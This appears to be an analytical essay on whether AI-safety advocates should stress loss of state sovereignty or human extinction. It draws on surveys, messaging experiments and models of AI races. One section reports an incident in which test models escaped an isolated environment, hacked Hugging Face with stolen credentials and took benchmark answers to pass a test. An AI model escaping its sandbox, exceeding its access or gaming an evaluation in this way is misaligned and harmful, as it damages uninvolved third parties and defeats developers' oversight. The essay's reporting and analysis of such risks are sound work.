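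Soares objects to substitutes, such as job losses or data centres' water use. The sovereignty argument is not quite a substitute, because an AI takeover is part of what he fears. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely and extinction uncertain can make the argument honestly. But his objection does apply to anyone who is sure that everyone will die and tells ministers only that the state might lose its authority.

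Both sides rely mainly on private conversations, and officials who accept dinner invitations from AI campaigners may not be typical. Soares also lists praise for the book from former security officials, including Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but the extinction message didn't put him off, and he thought the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

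### What security practitioners believe

Shanahan also co-wrote the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 American security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. They acknowledge that this probably attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in the project, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

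The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%, but 87% put the chance at 10% or more. Only 25% thought a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 was that likely. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62% (87 minus 25) put the chance of AI escaping human control at 10% or more but the chance of a global catastrophe below 10%.

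This offers some support for the sovereignty argument, because it suggests that many security practitioners already distinguish loss of control from mass death. But "outside human control" is vague, and could describe a program that runs unchecked on the internet for a few days as well as one that displaces a government.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give more prominence to another result: 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable. This does not by itself show that a majority favours restraint, because the figure includes people whose estimate exactly matched their limit, and people with a very low limit could give an estimate above it while still thinking catastrophe unlikely. In the foreword, Shanahan and his co-author say that respondents leaned towards caution when asked to balance speed against safety.

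When respondents ranked the three greatest AI threats to American security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons. Disinformation came next with 51%. People gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied with security flaws in AI systems at 39%. An advocate who calls AI a national security threat will therefore probably make this audience think of an enemy first. Still, 39% is a respectable result for ceding agency, a danger that involves no enemy and no deaths.

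Almost all of them (96%) also said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They disagreed on wider policy. In their written answers, some wanted to win the competition with China, and others wanted to move resources into arms control even if that made American AI less capable.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners what they believed but not what had persuaded them. The nearest experiment on actual policymakers is older. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff and an AI think tank emailed all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators, as described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). They randomly varied the message. Some legislators received a story, others expert information, and a control group only background about the think tank. Some messages dealt with economic and geopolitical competition, and others with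 social and ethical harms.

The researchers then counted who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar. Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the control group, and expert information worked about as well. A geopolitical story about competition between the United States and China did no better than one about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. But clicking shows curiosity rather than support for a law, and none of the emails was about losing control of AI. State legislators also don't run defence policy.

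### How the public responds to extinction

Most Americans will agree that extinction is worth preventing. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, 70% agreed with the sentence from that year's extinction statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same sentence. But agreeing takes little effort, so these results don't show how much people care.

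Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% of voters did both, since 25% expected extinction but didn't rank AI that high. That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among voters in general. Accepting the conclusion of the mass-death argument seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters wanted politicians to prioritize AI.

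In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) sought to learn which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which displayed four of the messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. On average, each person saw each message about three times. A score of zero meant that people picked a message as the most compelling about as often as they picked it as the least compelling.

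Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked only fourth of six themes.

The method only ranks themes against each other, so the weakest theme might still persuade many people who saw it alone. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and the same could have happened to existential risk. None of the six themes was about a state losing its authority. The closest was weapons of mass destruction, which is about security but also mass death.

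Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the result: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic to them, and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test didn't check any of these explanations, but if they are right, the sovereignty argument avoids only the first. A machine taking over the government is just as far outside most people's experience as a machine killing everyone. Memories of occupation or dictatorship might help the argument in some countries. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly think the 1983 television film *The Day After* changed minds about nuclear war partly because so many viewers had lived through the Second World War.

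### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 the public got a real example of AI systems escaping control. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, revealed a break-in to part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the entire attack to an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models were behind it, but five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

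OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. For the test, it made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It kept them in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but the models found an unknown flaw in software there and used it to get online. They then worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws, and took the answers from the company's database. The operation involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

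The intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI later discovered that its models had also used accounts on four other services, and it deactivated the prototype.

Nobody died in the incident, and no government lost authority. According to OpenAI, the models were fixated on passing a test, and there is no evidence that they were seeking power for its own sake. The incident strongly supports the premise that an AI system can escape its developer's control and harm people who never agreed to take part. It is much weaker evidence that such a system would try to displace a government or could succeed.

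Within weeks, the research company Engagious was using the story to test messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which lines work.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script backed its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it and many were horrified. They stopped treating catastrophic risk as fearmongering, and several brought up *Terminator* or *2001: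 A Space Odyssey* without being asked about films.

This is useful evidence that an example can persuade where expert authority could not. It doesn't show how large the effect was, because Engagious reports no scores and did not randomly assign people to scripts. Between rounds, the company also replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious does not say who paid for the research.

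Engagious recommends a script that moves from present problems to the incident and then to three future dangers: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans on its own. The second danger is close to the sovereignty argument, but Engagious doesn't report how people reacted to each one. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including a kill switch and federal testing, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Advocates of moderate measures like these may not need to win the argument about extinction or sovereignty.

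Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting hold of chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, though most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

### What polls ask about security

Pollsters ask about AI and national security far more often than about AI and sovereignty, and their results depend heavily on the wording. The AI Policy Institute, which argues for stronger oversight of AI, ran its own survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the survey, and *AI Toplines* (2026), also from the institute, gives the exact questions. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that also favours regulation, covers 750 Republican voters in May.

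Other polls ask about the race with China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, which the research organisation paid for with its own income and donations. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) is based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research, where he works. He names no outside sponsor.

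| Poll | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Whether there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, which Congress should address | 84% agreed |
| AI Policy Institute | Whether government experts should test models for national security risks, with arguments for and against | 59% for, 23% against |
| AI Policy Institute | Whether keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining its advantage matters more than developers' freedom to innovate | 71% yes, 17% no |
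| AI Policy Institute | Whether to agree safety standards with other countries, with a warning that China might carry on without restrictions | 55% for, 26% against |
| ARI | Whether to support a plan President Trump was considering to test AI for national security risks | 77% of Republicans for |
| RAND | How important it is for the US to lead the world in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% said 6 or more |
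| Pew Research Center | How important it is for the US to lead the world in AI | 43% said extremely or very |
| Swartz | Whether to have stricter rules even if China might take the lead | A majority said yes (he gives no percentage) |

The statement about losing control drew 84% agreement without mentioning deaths or extinction, so a message doesn't need to mention mass death for the public to agree with it. But people often agree with statements like this one, which combines a claim about risk with a demand on Congress and was presented without an opposing argument.

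The question about national security testing got the lowest support of the eight the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight. The questions differ in too many other ways to show that security language puts voters off. A bill requiring companies to test their own models before release got 71% support, and that question also mentioned bad actors using AI as a weapon. Voters may have preferred testing by companies to testing by government experts.

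The institute's question about a formal safety review, which 65% supported, is a closer comparison. Republican support was nearly the same for the review (66%) and the security tests (65%), while Democratic support was 64% for the review and 56% for the tests. With about 350 people from each party, some of that drop could be due to chance. Democrats may also have been reluctant to give the Trump administration more influence over technology companies. If the difference is real, security wording affects which people support a policy more than it affects total support.

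In ARI's poll, 77% of Republicans supported nearly the same kind of testing, 12 points more than in the AI Policy Institute's poll. ARI's question mentioned Trump and included no criticism of the plan. The gap between the two polls is larger than the gap between the institute's own questions about security and a formal review, so it would be rash to conclude much from either poll's wording alone.

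RAND's researchers called their survey result "a resounding yes" to the idea that the United States must win the AI race. Pew's more recent figure looks much lower, mainly because Pew offered answers in words instead of numbers, and it excludes the 34% who said leadership was somewhat important. Neither pollster asked what people would give up for the lead. Change Research did, and most voters accepted the risk of losing it in return for stricter rules. In a March 2025 survey by the same company, most voters also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China down.

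Polls from groups with an interest in the answer have similar results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members worry about AI copying their work. In that poll, guardrails were more popular than leading China. In another AI Policy Institute survey, of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June, two thirds put keeping powerful AI from adversaries ahead of faster innovation. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) presents this as evidence that voters put security first. The result supports that claim, but "security" in the question means keeping AI from rivals, not whether Americans can control their own systems.

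Awkwardly, the voters most open to a security message are also the ones most attached to American leadership in AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction worked best with Trump voters and the oldest people. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% thought so, compared with 26% of those under 30.

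### Messages about rivals

Before ChatGPT, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested whether talk of a rival changes what people want. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a National Security Council official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking appealing to the good of all humanity.

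Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

The nationalist article barely changed participants' answers. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but it did not noticeably increase support for cooperation. This suggests that it is easier to persuade people to oppose an arms race than to support one. The nationalist article may also have had little effect because every participant had just read that an arms race was under way and, on average, participants already leaned slightly towards more investment.

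The Hawking article also warned of a catastrophic war yet had little effect, which makes the result harder to interpret. Perhaps its appeal to humanity weakened the warning, or perhaps readers at the time paid more attention to Musk. Zhang and Dafoe changed the speaker and the message together, so their experiment can't separate their effects. Many respondents also saw no conflict between cooperating with China and investing more in military AI. Of those who wanted to cooperate, 29% also wanted to invest more.

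*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey in nine countries in which people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. They suggest that some people may think their own country can't do without such a dangerous technology. Another possibility they mention is that people who pay attention to AI consider it important for both good and ill. The survey shows a correlation, so it doesn't establish that warning people about AI makes them want more military AI, but advocates of restraint can't assume that a frightened public will want less of it.

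The experiment in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* comes closest to testing a security message about advanced AI, but it had only 42 participants, all from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a popular topic. About half first imagined being a US president whose advisers said that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself and that China was about to give it control of its armed forces. The advisers urged an immediate strike.

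People who read this scenario gave higher estimates of the chance that the two countries would cooperate within the next century. The estimate rose from 23% to 28% for mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres, and from 13% to 19% for a mutual pause in AI development. But 38% of them, or about eight people, also authorised the strike. The sample is far too small and unusual to generalise from, and expecting cooperation is different from supporting it. Still, the same story raised expectations of cooperation and led several readers to authorise the strike, so a study that measures only one kind of response could miss the other.

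### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to compare the sovereignty argument with the mass-death argument. The British lawmakers' campaign on superintelligence uses both, so it can't show which is more persuasive. Researchers who use the word "sovereignty" may present it as something a country loses by cooperating. For example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on AI regulation, asks people whether their country should work with others on global problems even if that reduces its national sovereignty. An advocate who proposes a treaty to protect sovereignty would have to overcome the common idea that treaties erode it.

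A good test would vary the harm and its cause separately, because a message about China's AI differs from a message about extinction in both respects. Four groups would read one message each:

| | The cause is an AI system that nobody controls | The cause is a rival state with superior AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most people die | A misaligned AI kills most of the population | The rival uses AI-designed weapons to kill most of the population |
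| Nobody dies, but the state loses its authority for good | The AI overrules the elected government | The rival dictates the government's decisions |

A fifth group would read something unrelated. All four messages should have the same length, speaker and stated probability, which would avoid the confusion between Musk and Hawking. Everyone would then say whether they supported compulsory safety tests, a treaty that also restricted their own country, and a crash programme to build superintelligence first. Each proposal should state a realistic cost. Participants would also rank AI against other political issues and answer the same questions again a month later, since an effect that disappears in a week is of little use to a campaign.

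This would need a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level and with support near 50%, the number of people in each group is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Five groups would take about 7,850 people, nearly eight times as many as the AI Policy Institute surveyed in June.

Comparing the two rows would show whether mentioning the death toll affects support for the treaty. If support were about the same in both, advocates could drop extinction without losing much. Comparing the columns would show how naming a rival affects support for the crash programme. If only the messages about a rival increased that support, advocates could use the sovereignty argument fairly safely as long as they blamed uncontrolled AI. If the message about an AI overruling the government increased it too, the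 argument would encourage racing even in its most careful form.

Voters might respond differently from officials, who know more and have budgets to defend. Researchers could use Schiff and Schiff's method to test state legislators, with about 1,460 in each of the five groups, and offer them a letter to sign instead of a link to click. There are too few ministers and members of Congress for an experiment of this size, so researchers would have to test their advisers and staff instead.

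## How concern for sovereignty can become a case for racing

In 1998 Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published a theory of how an issue becomes a matter of national security. They called the process securitization, and it helps explain how a warning about AI could end in a race to build it. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the theory, the process comes down to four steps:

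1. Someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, says that a danger threatens the survival of something the audience values. Usually this is the state, but it can be humanity.
2. The speaker says that the danger is urgent.
3. The speaker asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or a suspension of the usual rules.
4. The audience accepts the claim and, with it, the measures.

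The theory applies whether or not the danger is real, so a government could go through all four steps over an approaching asteroid or a harmless religious sect. The steps also don't guarantee that the speaker and the audience have the same danger in mind, which matters a great deal for AI.

| Step | The threat is an AI system | The threat is a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The state could lose its authority to a system nobody controls | The state could lose its independence to a country with better AI |
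| Urgency | Developers may build the system within a few years | The rival may build it first |
| Exceptional measures | Limits on development, at home as well as abroad | Emergency funding, secrecy and fewer safety rules |

Someone can agree with the middle column until the last row and then choose the measures on the right. Two American officials have come close to doing this, in remarks that the International Center for Law & Economics quotes. Vice President Vance worried that if the United States paused AI development to deal with safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In his account, AI is an instrument of the People's Republic of China, and the danger comes from pausing. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, didn't deny that AI might be misaligned, but he told the armed forces that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

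Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest why a rival state so easily replaces the AI system as the perceived threat. They cite Buzan and Wæver's view that loyalty to a state is more durable than loyalty to humanity, perhaps because a state has a clear outsider to define itself against. They also cite Nathan Sears, who blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of earlier attempts to unite states against dangers to all of humanity.

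Their own study of 25 American texts distinguishes the language of threat, which is about enemies and emergencies, from the language of risk, which is about causes of harm and how to manage them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. About 20% of the passages they coded in it concerned regulation, and under 2% concerned military matters. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, 3% concerned regulation and 11% concerned military matters. That report mentioned China 696 times.

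Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk, but they don't think a national security argument always leads to racing. A government that requires developers to stop their models from helping with biological weapons protects its neighbours as well as itself. Requiring AI companies to guard their models against Chinese spies also makes the models harder for terrorists to steal.

### When racing looks rational

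The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result or a forecast. It gives the value of a policy to a government as:

value = (1 − d) × (w + (1 − w) × r)

Here *d* is the chance that AI escapes control, and *w* is the chance that the country leads its rival if AI doesn't escape. A world in which the country leads is worth 1, a world in which AI escapes is worth 0, and *r* is the worth of a world that the rival leads. Suppose racing makes escape more likely but also improves the country's chance of leading:

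| Policy | Chance of escape (d) | Chance of leading otherwise (w) | Value if r = 0 | Value if r = 0.35 | Value if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 30% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Restraint | 10% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Racing is worth 0.56 + 0.14r and restraint 0.45 + 0.45r, where r is the value of a world led by the rival relative to one led by the minister's own government. Racing is therefore the better policy when r is below 0.11 ÷ 0.31, or about 0.35, and restraint is better when r is above that. Two ministers who agree about every risk that AI poses can still choose opposite policies if they disagree about r. A minister who counts only deaths would put r near 1 and should choose restraint, because a world under the rival's leadership need not contain many more deaths. If a minister thinks that rule by the rival would be a total loss, r is 0 and the minister should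 race.

The result also depends on the other numbers, as these variations show:

| What changes | Racing is better if r is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 |
| Racing is almost as safe as restraint (d = 12%) | 0.93 |
| Racing is more dangerous (d = 40%) | 0.09 |
| The rival speeds up too, so racing gives only a 60% chance of leading | Racing is never better |

An official who doubts that AI will escape needs little fear of the rival to favour racing, so concern for sovereignty is only one way of reaching that conclusion. The last row is more encouraging, because even if rule by the rival is worth nothing, racing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of leading from 50% to more than 64%. It may not do so if the rival responds.

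### Fear of the rival in published race models

The illustration borrows its main idea from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, so *r* equals 1 − *e*, and the switch in the illustration comes at an enmity of about 0.65.

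Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

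With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is zero at an enmity of 0.5, 37.5% at 0.8, and 50% at 1.

The illustration assumed that the government's view of its rival did not affect the risk of escape. Armstrong and colleagues show that hostility can raise that risk, because teams that dread losing take fewer precautions. A speech that lowers r could therefore make racing both more attractive and more dangerous.

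In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) apply the model to states and add luck, so the better-prepared state doesn't always win. They also make the loser's payoff depend on enmity, which they say might be high because the states may already be rivals or because the technology may give the winner great power over the loser. The sovereignty argument includes both claims when the threat it describes is a foreign government. They add that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

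A state may also race because it thinks its rival is further ahead than it is, as the United States did with both intercontinental missiles and the atomic bomb. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

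Better information doesn't always help. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that two states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but may drastically cut back on safety when they learn they are close. This finding comes from a model of perfectly rational states, and the historical cases illustrate the model without testing it. The model also takes enmity as given, so it can't show whether a minister's speech would increase it.

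In the two older models, a rival's victory can be as bad as a disaster, but a disaster can never be worse than victory by the most hateful rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, let the loss of control be far worse than subordination to a rival. This change matters a great deal for the sovereignty argument.

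The same change in the illustration sets rule by the rival at 0 and escape at −k. Racing is then worth 0.56 − 0.3k and restraint 0.45 − 0.1k, so restraint is better when k is above 0.55. A government can regard rule by its rival as a catastrophe and still prefer restraint if it thinks an AI system nobody controls would be considerably worse. The obvious reason to think so is that the AI might kill everyone.

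If advocates describe both the AI and the rival simply as threats to a government's authority, officials have little reason to fear the AI more, and r falls towards 0. The prospect of mass death gives them that reason. An advocate who leaves out extinction to sound more moderate may therefore make racing look more sensible.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous for the country that starts it.

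One danger of racing is war, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have good reason to attack its rival's data centres before the rival finished its AI project. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem. A country whose spies got in could copy the research and keep up, but one that couldn't get in would have more reason to attack. A country might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

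Even without a war, the country might lose control of the AI it built. An advantage over every other army would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. But fast progress leaves little time to develop ways of controlling a system that could defeat any army, including that of the country that built it.

If the system did stay under control, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the country had over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably end liberal democracy, especially after a hurried and secret project. This is a sovereignty argument against racing, and it can favor restraint even for a government that completely refuses to accept rule by a rival. In the illustration with r = 0, restraint is the better choice if a lead gained by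 racing is valued at less than 0.80 instead of 1.

In their numerical example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction will accept the 10% risk and build. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the remote possibility that an atomic test would destroy the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In effect, he put r well above 0 even for one of the worst governments in history.

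Katzke and Futerman don't need officials to agree with Compton. They argue that the choice to race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. Many people instead treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The illustration can produce either. Assume that the chance of escape is 30% if anybody races, that a country racing alone has an 80% chance of leading, and that two countries racing together have equal chances:

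| Worth of a rival's lead | Both restrain | This country races alone | The rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

In the first row, the country should race whatever its rival does, although both countries would be better off if neither raced. In the second, it should race only if its rival does. Fear of the rival can therefore turn a situation in which mutual trust would be enough to prevent a race into one in which each side would cheat on a treaty even if it trusted the other to comply.

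Trust dilemmas aren't easy to escape either. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is more than one in nine. With r = 0.5 in the illustration, it would need to be more than 70% sure that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman are confident that imperfect inspections would be good enough because they think a race would be disastrous for both sides. A government that expected smaller dangers would want much better inspections.

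*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, they prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do.

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies less to officials who don't expect a decisive advantage. In 2024 they thought most American politicians only wanted to stay generally ahead of China in technology. They don't object to that goal, since a country can have better chips and more AI in its factories without rushing to build superintelligence.

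### Giving up safety rules

A government can also race by removing rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The same year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States said the country would lose to China without it.

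Abiri thinks supporters of dropping AI rules to win the race make three false promises. The first is a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is faster innovation, but clear rules can attract investment and make it easier for companies to know what they are liable for. The third is security, but dropping the rules removes safeguards against hacking and disinformation now, biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. If every country drops its rules because the others might, they all lose protection and nobody gains much of a lead.

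The point about lasting leads is the most important, because a lead that disappears within months barely changes which country ends up in charge. But the figures compare test scores, and a small gap in scores could still matter in a cyberwar. Rapid copying also weakens the case for purely national rules, since dangerous abilities that a country keeps out of its own models may soon appear in someone else's. Deregulation makes the release of uncontrollable AI more likely, but Abiri goes too far in saying that it guarantees it.

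In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) are more concerned with the AI that armed forces already want to use. They discuss risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody has to act. During the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accepted in everyday life. He thought experts should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide how much to accept.

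Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies, and some groups that campaign for AI safety, now make that decision themselves. They cite an arms race and existential risk to justify putting unreliable systems into weapons and critical infrastructure. A country that adopts such systems to stay ahead of China may give China more weaknesses to exploit. This criticism is uncomfortable for people who make the sovereignty argument, because their warnings could help companies sell defence ministries software that engineers would not approve for a nuclear power station.

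The nuclear comparison makes the Cold War, or at least the period before it, look a little more careful than it was. Starr's careful limits were for power stations, not wartime weapons. The physicist Edward Teller feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he and some colleagues were still worried when the Manhattan Project tested it. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that American spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance as the bomb became more achievable.

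His limits are also measured in deaths. An AI system could slowly take over a ministry's decisions without killing anyone, and so stay well within those limits. A risk threshold for sovereignty would need a different measure, such as the longest time ministers could tolerate being unable to overrule a system.

### The case for racing

Countries were competing over AI before ministers began to worry about losing control of it. According to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whichever nation led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal that year of leading by 2030. The British government's sentence about "non-aligned" AI came four years later. Abiri accepts that companies were using competition as an argument against regulation before anyone applied that argument to AI.

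A great deal of money is also at stake. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend not to call the competition as a whole an arms race, mainly because AI has so many uses besides weapons. Those uses would give companies and governments reasons to hurry even if nobody mentioned sovereignty, since Chinese and American companies would still want each other's customers.

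This is a good reply to the claim that the sovereignty argument is to blame for the whole race, but it doesn't show that the argument is harmless. Commercial rivals can compete while accepting the same safety tests, as aircraft manufacturers do, whereas a government that thinks its independence is at stake may decide that accepting such tests is too risky.

Another reply is that a country with a comfortable lead can take more care. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so doubling the lead doubles safety, until safety is complete. In the illustration, suppose a country races, gets ahead and uses part of its lead to make AI safer, reducing the chance of escape from 30% to 20%. Racing is then better for any r below about 0.66, instead of 0.35. Beall reasoned similarly in his testimony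 about two races. He wanted the United States to hold China back so that the United States could take more care.

The difficulty is getting the leading country to slow down. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear Germany would lose. Governments may find new reasons to hurry, and companies will want to use the data centres they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on. A promise to slow down later would be more credible if it specified how large a lead was enough and who would decide when the country had reached it.

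There is a little experimental evidence on this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a game, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half, but each unsafe choice added to the risk of a setback at the end. People who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development, and so did people whose opponents had just chosen it.

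Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, which fits the claim that a lead allows for more safety. But this result was fragile. It applied when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first choice. The researchers had set out to test a different prediction, that people would be more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and they found no difference. The 338 people in the main analysis were also playing a short game, so their choices may not reflect how governments would behave.

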